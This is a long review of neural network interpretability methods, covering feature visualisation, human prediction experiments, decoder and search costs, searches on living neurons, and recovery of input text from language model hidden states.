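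An image can also score low even if it contains the cause. An image of a tennis ball without a court wouldn't excite the hidden units for green surfaces and white lines, even if the ball alone drives the class unit. The low scores are good evidence that synthetic images activate the class unit through an unusual path, but we can't tell from them whether those images leave out the cause or only what usually accompanies it.

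Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading but its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Even if a better search found the image that activates a unit most, the unit's responses to other images would remain mostly unknown. Geirhos and colleagues formalise this by treating a unit as a function $f$ that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every image, with pixel values also between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation gives the viewer an image with the highest activation, an image with the lowest, and the two activations $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer then uses some rule to predict the activation $\hat f(x)$ of any new image $x$.

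Someone who always guesses the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule and every unit, there is a unit $f'$ with the same visualisation for which

$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - \hat f(x) \right| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the usual way, and even for functions that never decrease as a pixel gets brighter. A second theorem shows that no rule is guaranteed to tell whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

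Images that minimise and maximise a unit's activation don't determine how it responds to images in between. For example, two units that each take a single pixel as input could both have an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white. The first unit's activation stays at 0 until mid-grey and then rises steadily to 1, while the second's rises to 1 by mid-grey and stays there. Black and white are valid visualisations of both units, so a prediction for mid-grey based only on them would be the same for both. Since the actual activations are 0 and 1, that prediction would be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

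This result depends on judging predictions by the single worst image, whereas a researcher may care about typical ones. If the viewer guesses that the activation equals the brightness, the average error over all brightness levels is 0.25 for either unit, compared with 0.375 if the viewer always guesses 0.5. The visualisation can therefore improve predictions on average without improving the worst-case guarantee.

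The theorem also allows any unit in the given class of functions, however unlikely training is to produce it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how often such units occur in practice. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

Another assumption is that the visualisation only maximises the unit's activation, with no prior. Suppose one unit's activation is the brightness of the left pixel, $x_1$, and another's is the darkness of the right pixel, $1 - x_2$. A bright left pixel with a dark right one maximises both, and the reverse minimises both. But if both pixels are bright, the first unit's activation is 1 and the second's is 0. Penalising the search for moving away from mid-grey would distinguish the units, because each unit's irrelevant pixel would stay grey. Geirhos and colleagues agree that such a penalty could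 make linear units like these predictable.

Knowing how fast the unit's activation can change also helps. In the one-pixel example, if the activation can't change faster than the brightness, it has to equal the brightness everywhere. For real networks, the limit would have to be similarly tight, but adversarial examples show that small changes to an image can have large effects.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

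The theorem does not establish how well people can predict the responses of units in trained networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels from many layers of InceptionV1. In the basic version, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. They had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, strongly activates the channel. The reference images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs from ImageNet. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

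Ten people took part in the first experiment. The second had 23 participants, both experts and laypeople, and also tested simpler sets of reference images.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from each extreme, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine from each extreme, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongly activating image, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

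Without any reference images, people in the first experiment were close to chance, so the synthetic images helped. But the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, helped more in every condition. People also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident. Accuracy with synthetic images fell from 82% in the first experiment to 72% with the same set-up in the second, while accuracy with photographs hardly changed.

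Neither expertise nor the choice of channels explains the difference. Experts did about as well as laypeople, and channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations were only slightly, and not significantly, easier than random ones.

Participants had to judge photographs, and one group of references also consisted of photographs, so the comparison may seem unfair. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are usually meant to predict how a network responds to natural images. The task is appropriate by that standard, which is fidelity in the wider sense.

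However, people can do well on the task even if they have learned the wrong cause. In the earlier example, the unit responds only to the left of two correlated pixels. If the new pictures have left pixels of 2 and −2, their right pixels will average 1.8 and −1.8, with little spread. Someone who believes the unit responds to the right pixel would still choose correctly almost every time. Photographs show the usual surroundings of whatever drives a unit, so some of their advantage may come from such correlates.

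### Predicting the effect of a change

Separating causes from correlates requires changing the image. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) asked people which of two partly hidden copies of a strongly activating photograph excites a unit more. In one copy, a square of 90 by 90 pixels hid the region whose loss reduces the activation most. In the other, it hid the region whose loss reduces it least. The later MACO study used the same task. If a unit responds only to the left of two pixels, someone who thinks it responds to the right one would choose incorrectly, because covering the left pixel removes the activation and covering the right one changes nothing.

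The experiments involved 323 people recruited online, and each person saw only one kind of reference image. The main comparison had 50 people in each of five groups:

- *Synthetic images* came from Olah and colleagues' method.
- *Photographs* were the ones that activate the unit most.
- *A mixture* combined five photographs with four synthetic images.
- *Blurred photographs* were sharp only in the most important region.
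- *No reference images* served as the control.

People who saw synthetic images chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 66–67% for the other three kinds of reference image and 60% for the control group, which saw none. All four kinds were significantly better than no reference images, but none was significantly better than another. That includes the mixture, although researchers often look at both kinds of image together. Someone who saw no reference images and always chose the copy that leaves the main object visible would be right about 63% of the time.

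This is evidence against the claim that optimised images isolate causes in a way that people can use. It also fits the suspicion about correlates, because the photographs lost their advantage once correlates stopped helping. But the task made it hard for any method to stand out. Two of the researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. The square also had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the part that matters. Performance tended to be better when the two squares differed more in their effects on the activation.

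### Larger and newer networks

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time for units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and included vision transformers and some networks trained on 400 million captioned images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

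People answered correctly about 80% of the time when the references were photographs, with little difference between networks. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network. Newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and two of them, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder.

Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50. Such a network has fewer adversarial patterns for the search to find, so this result supports the idea that these patterns are part of the problem. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images, however, so removing the patterns closes only part of the gap.

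Making the task slightly harder had a much larger effect. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but drew the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of from the most extreme. Performance fell nearly to chance with synthetic references and also dropped sharply with photographs. Even an image that accurately shows what excites a unit most may therefore be little help in predicting its more ordinary responses. For example, the tennis feature of DINOv3 seemed to respond to courts at low activations and to balls at high ones.

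Geirhos and colleagues used data from this study to test their theory's prediction that units should be easier to understand if they behave more like linear functions. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started gradient ascent from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction over the first few steps. People had done better on units whose gradient turned less, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their score. Their score showed no relationship with a measure of how straight the whole search path was, so the evidence is preliminary.

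### What the experiments leave untested

All three studies with human participants and the comparison of paths through the network used the method from *Feature Visualization*. These studies show that the method has serious weaknesses, but methods with better priors may do better. MACO and VITAL both did better in their developers' own tests with hidden squares.

VITAL might also do better in the comparison of paths, because it matches the activations of real images in several layers instead of only maximising one unit's activation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their comparison on every new visualisation method.

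Other evidence for newer methods includes the DGN-AM controls, which show that a generator can display a class unit's unnatural preferences, and the DINOv3 ratings, which measure whether several images share a clear concept. Neither tests whether people can predict how a unit will respond to a new photograph.

None of these prediction experiments used images from a learned decoder. Shirahama and colleagues had graduate students rate how closely images from a trained decoder resembled the original photographs. Judging resemblance is a different skill from predicting a unit's response, and a decoder can reconstruct a photograph well without showing what any one unit contributes.

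The two-pixel example suggests that images from a decoder that receives only the unit's activation should help people choose between photographs, much as photographs do, because the decoder brightens both pixels. The images should be less useful for predicting the effect of hiding one pixel, unless people can also compare images in which the two pixels vary separately. An experiment could test this by giving each group of participants decoder samples, gradient-ascent images or photographs for the same units.

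The above-chance results remain the best argument for gradient ascent. They are consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee but not success with particular units. Geirhos and colleagues explain that for every unit a viewer interprets correctly, some other possible unit has the same visualisation and would mislead that viewer. The experiments suggest that people often interpret real units correctly, at least when they only have to distinguish extreme cases. But a researcher looking at a single unit has no general way to know whether its visualisation is misleading.

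### Goodfire's case for legible neurons

If a visualisation is hard to interpret, the neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or the method may be showing it badly. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued as a working hypothesis that researchers had too often attributed such cases to the neurons. Cammarata had earlier co-written some of the best-known evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

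Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to problems with the architecture, and says weak tools made those problems look worse. In a version retrained with later architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data, he considers 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

A famous mixed neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, attributes the confusion partly to visualisation. Gradient ascent takes shortcuts to a high activation, and because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs, it adds stray whiskers and fur to the image. Researchers then mistake these details for what the neuron detects.

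Cammarata's team adjusted the penalties to make the search follow the activations that real images produce in the network. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. By their account, the neuron detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, flames and the front of a car, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

高 describes a similar error with a group of supposed dog neurons that also carried information about cars. Gradient ascent tended to produce images of dogs because dogs far outnumber cars in the training data. After tracing gradients and removing connections, the team concluded that the neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera.

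This diagnosis fits the comparison of paths by Geirhos and colleagues, since Cammarata's team changed the search to address the same mismatch. But a search that has to follow the activations of real images will do well in that comparison by design. Its images are also closer to dataset examples, which can contain misleading correlations. A broad description such as "V shape" is easy to apply to many pictures after seeing them. Simple drawings of V shapes, and photographs of cats with unusually round faces, would test that description more directly.

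高 reports that more than 99% of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer have become clear with the new tools. This is also in some tension with the 2023 experiments, where people found ConvNeXt's units no easier to predict than GoogLeNet's. Weak visualisation methods can't explain that result, because it held even when the references were photographs. Both findings could still be right, since the experiments sampled units from many layers and gave participants only a set of extreme images. A researcher with better tools may find a description that participants missed. But a description can seem clear and still predict poorly, so a count of clear neurons needs a prediction test to support it.

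Other researchers have questioned how much the essay's evidence shows. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

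A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does include prediction tests, though for a language model, a version of Qwen. AI agents wrote short descriptions of its neurons. Given only a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier, as the extreme photographs did in the first human experiments.

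The model could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is more informative than a high activation after gradient ascent, which can result from any quirk that raises the activation. Text written from a description should activate the neuron only if the description captures something that drives it, though the neuron may also respond to things that the description leaves out.

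### From hypotheses to interventions

A synthesised image can suggest what to test even if it is not reliable evidence of a cause. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation for exploration, not confirmation, and combining it with dataset examples and other methods. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, November 2026) takes the same position on inversion, calling it a "hypothesis-discovery instrument". In this approach, researchers use inversion to identify parts of a network that may be worth examining, then test those hypotheses with interventions on new inputs.

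Shu's main example concerns how classifiers treat backgrounds. Earlier inversions had suggested that a classifier's channels retain a photograph's background whether they raise or lower a class's score. When the network combines the channels, the object remains prominent but much of the background cancels out. If some units cancel the effect of the background, weakening them should make the background matter more, but no inverted image can confirm this prediction.

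To test this, Shu edited the background texture of photographs and measured how much the edit changed the difference between two class scores. Shu used one set of images to select the units that seemed to oppose the change, then weakened those units' response to the edit by 10% on images not used in the selection.

In a vision transformer, Shu measured the effect on two such differences for 264 new images. Weakening one group of 384 units increased the edit's average effect on the first difference by about 0.00019 and reduced it on the second by about 0.00011. Weakening a second group did the opposite, with changes of about −0.00008 and +0.00041. The same units can reduce the background's influence on one decision and increase it on another. A picture of what these units respond to would not show this, because it leaves out how the rest of the network uses them. The effects are very small,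 so they support the proposed mechanism but do not show that it matters much for the classifier's decisions.

Shu's inversions use direct formulas rather than gradient searches or trained decoders, but they have a limitation that also applies to decoders. They could not replace the network's own gradients for ranking how different edits to the input affect the output. An inversion can accurately show what accompanies an activation and still be a poor guide to which changes would alter it, which is again the difference between a pattern and a filter.

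## What each method costs and what access it needs

Synthesised images mostly suggest what to test, and a network can have thousands of units to test, so each image should be cheap. If a method takes $T$ seconds to train and then $t$ seconds per image, $N$ images cost

$$T + Nt$$

seconds. Gradient ascent needs little or no training but a lot of time per image. For a learned decoder it is usually the other way round.

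In 2015, gradient inversion took about 6 seconds per image, while the decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained took 5 milliseconds. These figures are out of date, and they don't come from a controlled comparison, since Mahendran and Vedaldi reported the 6 seconds in a separate paper.

### Time and memory per image

Zhou and colleagues published newer figures in 2026. They ran four methods on DINOv3 features with one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory:

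| Method | Seconds per image | Peak memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 48 | 7,765 |
| EnergyDPS | 96 | 14,567 |
| DiffExplainer | 217 | 26,471 |
| Full scan of ImageNet | 4,252 | 3,865 |

Memory use depends largely on which networks the gradient passes through, because backpropagation normally stores each network's intermediate activations. MACO backpropagates through the target network only. EnergyDPS also backpropagates through a diffusion model, and DiffExplainer through a larger text-to-image generator. The scan has no backward pass, so it needs the least memory even though it processes 32 images at a time. All the methods except DiffExplainer would fit on a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory.

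MACO's running time depends on the number of steps. Zhou and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps, whereas Fel and colleagues used 256 in the original work. At the same speed per step, 256 steps would take about 12 seconds.

The figure for the scan is an upper bound on the time per feature, because a single scan can cover many features. One forward pass yields the activations of all the features in a layer, so a program can keep a running list of the best images for each one. Zhou and colleagues showed their raters four images per feature. Making four EnergyDPS images one after another takes 384 seconds, so a scan that returns four photographs per feature is faster for 12 or more features. The scan is faster than MACO for 23 or more. For the 100 features in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the scan works out at about 43 seconds per feature.

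The scan requires too much computation only for someone who wants to look at a few features, although Zhou and colleagues call it prohibitive. The computation grows with the size of the image collection, and a newly trained autoencoder requires another scan unless the researcher has saved the layer's activations.

Gradient ascent can also require preparation. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualised the features of a diffusion model, the search took about a minute per feature on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. But they first had to run the model on its training set to find the noise levels at which each feature is active, and this step used most of the compute. The whole study, including all the trials of different settings, took about 12 hours on eight GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, excluding training for the autoencoder, which they took from earlier work. They also saved time by searching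 over compressed codes, since backpropagating through the network that turns codes into pixels made the search roughly ten times slower.

### When a decoder pays off

A decoder becomes cheaper than a search once the time it saves per image has made up for its training. The break-even number of images is

$$N^* = \frac{T}{t_{\text{search}} - t_{\text{decoder}}}$$

If training takes 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 seconds, the decoder makes up for its training time after about 60,000 inversions, since it saves 5.995 seconds per image at the 2015 speeds. A faster decoder would hardly lower that number, because decoding already takes almost no time.

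The assumed 100 GPU-hours is realistic for a modern decoder. Neukirch and colleagues trained each FeatInv decoder for 45 to 60 hours on two L40 GPUs, which is 90 to 120 GPU-hours. They trained about five times as many models before settling on the final set-up, so developing a new decoder takes much more compute than training one with a known set-up.

FeatInv is much slower to run than the decoders of 2015, because it takes 50 denoising steps per image. Reconstructing 10,000 photographs took about 12 hours on one L40, or 4.3 seconds each. The table shows how this changes the break-even point, with 100 GPU-hours of training throughout:

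| Time per search | Time per decoded image | Break-even number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s (2015) | 0.005 s (2015) | 60,000 |
| 6 s (2015) | 4.3 s (50 denoising steps) | 210,000 |
| 12.3 s (MACO, 256 steps) | 4.3 s | 45,000 |
| 48 s (MACO, 1,000 steps) | 4.3 s | 8,200 |
| 48 s | 86 s (1,000 denoising steps) | Never |

The rows mix timings from different GPUs, so they are only rough guides. Fel and colleagues showed that MACO can match a representation, and the rows are based on the assumption that this takes as long as maximising a feature. Still, the number of steps each method takes clearly matters more than whether it is a search or a decoder. In the last row the decoder is slower than the search, so generating more images never makes up for the time spent training it.

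Every layer needs its own decoder, so the break-even number applies to each layer separately. AlexNet has eight layers, so training its decoders at 100 GPU-hours each would take 800 GPU-hours. Someone who wanted 10,000 reconstructions from every layer would avoid only about 133 hours of searching at the 2015 speed. Neukirch and colleagues describe this as a computational hurdle for their method too, and suggest that fine-tuning an existing decoder for a new network might reduce it.

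A generator used as a prior can instead be trained once and reused for many networks. DGN-AM's generator, for example, also works with classifiers other than CaffeNet, though its images get worse as the classifier's architecture differs more from CaffeNet's. If 100 GPU-hours of training serve 20 networks, each network's share is five GPU-hours. But the break-even formula doesn't apply, because every image still requires a search through the generator. The training makes the images more natural but doesn't save time. The same is true of the ready-made diffusion model in EnergyDPS.

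### Access to the network and to data

Gradient ascent needs the network's weights, and the network has to be differentiable. A decoder needs only a record of inputs and the activations they produced. After collecting these pairs, researchers need to run the network again only to check the results.

| Method | Gradients | New inputs to the network | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on pixels | Yes | Yes | None, or simple statistics such as MACO's average spectrum |
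| Search through a generator without gradients | No | Yes, often thousands | None beyond the generator's training images |
| Scan of real images | No | Yes | A large image collection |
| Trained decoder | No | Only for checking | Many pairs of inputs and activations |
| Gradient ascent on a fitted model of the unit | Only the model's | Only for checking | Many pairs of inputs and activations |

The training pairs should resemble the inputs the researcher cares about. Neukirch and colleagues tested their ConvNeXt decoder, trained on ImageNet photographs, on a collection of artistic images. Judging by eye, they found that it still recovered the content well, but that the style differed from the original more than it did for photographs. Their method also builds on an existing diffusion model, which may not be available in every field.

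### Living neurons: searches with recorded responses

Living neurons are a good test case because they provide no gradients. An experimenter can show an animal an image and count the electrical spikes a neuron fires, but cannot backpropagate through its brain.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm. They searched the codes of the same kind of generator that DGN-AM uses, with 4,096 numbers per code:

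1. Start with 40 codes that produce images of random grey textures.
2. Turn each code into an image, show it to a monkey for 100 milliseconds, and count the neuron's spikes.
3. Keep the ten codes with the strongest responses.
4. Create 30 new codes by combining and randomly changing existing ones, favouring those with strong responses.
5. Return to step 2, for up to 250 generations.

A full run shows up to 10,000 synthetic images, which takes 33 to 50 minutes including the blank screen after each image. Sessions lasted one to three hours, however, depending on how long the monkey would keep its eyes on the target. The search needs many more images without gradients because each image yields only a single score, the spike count, whereas a gradient would show which way to change all 4,096 numbers at once.

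The researchers ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of the experiments. The average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Responses to a fixed set of reference images, shown throughout, stayed roughly the same or fell slightly, so the neurons had not become more active overall.

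The evidence that synthetic images evoke stronger responses than natural ones is weaker. The strongest responses to the two kinds of image differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the synthetic image evoked the stronger response in 24 of those. Each search tries thousands of synthetic images, so taking the single strongest response may favour them by chance. Natural images evoked stronger responses in only a few experiments, including one where the site responded slightly more to photographs of a familiar animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown.

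Ponce and colleagues ran three searches for one neuron on different days, and each produced an image of a brown object with a smaller, round, pink or brown region on top that contained dark spots. When they tested the neuron with 2,550 natural images, it responded most to monkeys' bodies and faces. The synthetic image suggests what these photographs have in common, but the generator may have added some of the details. This is a reason to use two generators, as Wang and Ponce later did.

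### Living neurons: searches on a fitted model

Researchers can get gradients by recording a neuron's responses to thousands of photographs and training an artificial network to predict them. They then run gradient ascent on the network instead of the neuron. The search itself takes no time with the animal, but the quality of the result depends on how well the network predicts the neuron. The re-encoding check also becomes ambiguous, because an image can excite the network without exciting the neuron.

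*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) compared pixel ascent with a guided diffusion method similar to the later EnergyDPS. It tested both on two kinds of model of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area of the macaque brain. The "Gaussian" model reads features from a pretrained image classifier at a fixed location for each neuron. The "attention" model learns its features from the neural recordings, and the location it reads from can change with the image.

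To find out whether the images exploited quirks of one model, they made images for 90 neurons with one group of five models and measured the predicted responses in another group. In the table, all the responses are predictions:

| Images made with | Response predicted by | Pixel ascent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian models | Other Gaussian models | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Attention models | Gaussian models | 4.42 | 5.50 |
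| Attention models | Other attention models | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Gaussian models | Attention models | 5.51 | 6.53 |

Guided diffusion did better in every row, and the difference was significant in all but the first. But in most cases, changing the model had a larger effect than changing the method. Gaussian models predicted less than half as much response to images made with attention models as to images made with other Gaussian models. Both kinds of model were fitted to the same neurons, so at least one kind must be wrong about many of these images.

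Recordings can settle which model is closer to real neurons. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues compared both models with the responses of real V4 neurons to seven photographs and 48 images that an earlier study had made by pixel ascent on the Gaussian model. The attention model predicted these responses better, even though the 48 images were made using the Gaussian model. This doesn't show how strongly images from guided diffusion excite living neurons. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expect those images to excite neurons at least as strongly as images from pixel ascent, but they base this on predicted responses.

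Guided diffusion was also faster, taking 46 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, compared with 219 for pixel ascent. In the H100 comparison, however, EnergyDPS took twice as long as MACO. The number of steps probably explains most of the reversal. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used 1,000 steps of pixel ascent but only 50 or 100 denoising steps, each of which took two to four times as long. They estimate that the earlier V4 study used about 1.25 GPU-years to generate its images and that their method would have needed 0.25.

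Speed matters more for biological neurons than for artificial networks. An experimenter who wants to show the finished image to the same neuron must do so before losing contact with the cell, and the neuron's preferences can also drift over time.

Ascent on a fitted model should also stay within the range of images the model was trained on. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* smoothed the gradient at each of 1,000 steps and then reset the image's contrast to a value typical of the training photographs. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* used a generator trained on ImageNet to keep the images natural. It first generated 100 images for each of 1,000 classes, picked the classes with the best predicted brain responses, and then optimised the generator's noise input within those classes.

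A fitted model also makes it practical to scan a large image collection. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used one to screen 1.2 million ImageNet images for those that excite V4 neurons most and least. At the pace of the experiments by Ponce and colleagues, showing that many images to a monkey would take at least 67 hours of steady viewing.

Decoders also get around the missing gradients, by learning to map recorded brain activity directly to images. According to *Brain2GAN*, early work relied mainly on the primary visual cortex and often used simple stimuli such as contrast patterns or digits. Reconstructing complex natural images required features that capture higher-level content. Decoders usually combine the activity of many neurons, so a good reconstruction shows what the population represents but not what any single neuron responds to.

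## Recovering text from the activations of language models

Gradient ascent depends on making small changes to the input. This is possible with pixels and generator codes but not with text, because a language model takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token such as "dog" can only be replaced with a different token.

The model first looks up an *embedding* for each token, a fixed vector that the later layers process. The activations depend smoothly on the embeddings, so backpropagation still gives a gradient. But a small step along the gradient leads to a vector between token embeddings, which no text can produce. Trying every text is also infeasible. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens.

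### Rounding and token swaps

One remedy is to optimise the embeddings freely and then replace each one with the nearest token's embedding. Suppose embeddings are single numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, at 0, 2 and 5. A unit's activation is 0, 1 and 6 at these tokens, but it peaks at 10 when the embedding is 3. The search ends at 3, and rounding gives the token at 2, whose activation is only 1, even though the token at 5 gives 6. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, note that earlier work on the language model BERT ran into this problem.

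Another remedy keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. Let $E_v$ be the embedding of the current token at some position, and $g$ the gradient of the activation $a$ with respect to it. The estimated effect of swapping in token $w$ is

$$\Delta a \approx (E_w - E_v)^\top g$$

so one backward pass gives an estimate for every token at every position. In the example, if the current token is at 0 and the slope there is 1, the estimates for the other two tokens are 2 and 5. The actual changes are 1 and 6. The formula extends a straight line across a large gap, so its estimates can be far off. The search therefore runs the most promising swaps through the model and keeps one that actually raises the activation.

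### Fluent activation maximisation

A search that only maximises a unit produces gibberish, the textual equivalent of noise. Thompson and colleagues use a language model as the prior. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, they maximise

$$a(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} -\log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

The penalty is the average *cross-entropy*, which is high when the language model gives the actual tokens low probability. Its exponential is the *perplexity*. Excerpts of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. One standard deviation above this average corresponds to a perplexity of 121.

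The best penalty strength $\lambda$ differs between units, so their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation, tries eight strengths at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Use the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of every prompt, each with one token swapped for a listed one.
4. Run all 256 variants through the model, and keep the best one for each penalty strength.
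5. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt to help the search escape poor solutions.

A run tests about 77,000 variants and takes around 200 seconds on one workstation GPU.

Thompson and colleagues ran this once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, which also measured the perplexity:

| Neuron's layer | Highest activation with perplexity below 100 | Highest activation overall | Perplexity at the highest activation |
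|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 |

The neuron in layer 17 keeps 84% of its highest activation when the text has to be fluent, while the neuron in layer 7 keeps only 6%. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the text. The fluent prompt for layer 17, "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", suggests a topic, but the one for layer 22, "BURG Code and SA 2000-01:9, a", doesn't, even though its perplexity is slightly lower.

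Thompson and colleagues ran the method 60 times on one neuron in layer 10. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can miss most of what activates a neuron. One cause of this variation is that the method swaps one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, changing either token alone makes the text much less fluent, even if changing both would improve it.

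Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 contained a phrase that introduces an example, such as "for example", "i.e." or the Spanish "ejemplo". Misspellings such as "exmaple" also activated the neuron. Some prompts combined several triggers, as in "ie example, if", much as images optimized to activate a channel repeat the pattern it responds to. Many unrelated prompts produced activations below 5, so the label "example neuron" describes only the neuron's strongest responses.

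For this neuron, the search found prompts with higher activations than the best excerpts from 500 million tokens of the Pile, even at ordinary levels of fluency. For 350 random directions in activation space, the search also found higher activations than a scan of 100 million tokens when there was no limit on cross-entropy. But the scan did slightly better when Thompson and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. A search limited to fluent text may therefore not excite a unit more than real text does. Its clearest advantage is finding unusual triggers, such as misspellings, that would be rare in a collection of text.

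### Why hidden states can identify a text

Inversion is a different problem for text, because a whole representation can come from exactly one input. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski used gradients to recover short texts from the *hidden states* of GPT-2 small, which are the activation vectors of the last layer, one for each token. Their work rests on a 2025 proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, the map from texts to hidden states is *injective*, meaning that no two texts give the same hidden states.

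Recovering text from a language model's hidden states is plausible because there is ample room for every text to have its own hidden states. Choosing ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 156 bits of information, while the ten hidden states contain 768 numbers each, or about 246,000 bits at the usual 32 bits per number. An image classifier, by contrast, reduces 155,000 pixel values to 4,096 activations.

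One unit's value cannot identify the text, because a 32-bit number has only about 4 billion possible values. With $10^{47}$ texts, each value corresponds to about $10^{37}$ texts on average. Activation maximisation therefore still needs a prior, such as fluency, to choose among the texts that share a value.

Even when only one text fits, finding it can be hard. Injectivity guarantees that wrong texts give different hidden states, but not that the difference is large or that the gradient points towards the right text. Inversion is feasible here because each hidden state in GPT-2 depends only on the tokens up to that position, so one can find the tokens one at a time, from left to right. For ten tokens, trying the whole vocabulary at each position would take about 500,000 runs of the model, whereas trying every possible text would take about $10^{47}$.

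### Recovering a text one token at a time

Słowikowski and Majewski use gradients to shorten the list of candidates. For each position, their method works as follows:

1. Place an adjustable embedding after the tokens recovered so far. It can start at zero or at a random token's embedding.
2. Run the model and measure the squared difference between the resulting hidden state and the target.
3. Change the embedding to reduce the difference, and return to step 2 until it is very small or the steps run out.
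4. List the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the result, and run them through the model in order of distance.
5. Accept the first token that reproduces the target hidden state. If none does, accept the nearest one anyway.

They tested three settings on texts of ten tokens from a collection of web pages:

| Setting | Maximum steps | Maximum candidates | Texts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
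|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement from 66.9% to 97.5% to the longer candidate list, but they also doubled the number of steps. In another test, with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, the method recovered about 84% of texts, so the extra steps may explain much of the gain. The high-accuracy setting can also try a fifth of the vocabulary at each position, so it partly relies on brute force, although the correct token was usually near the top of the list.

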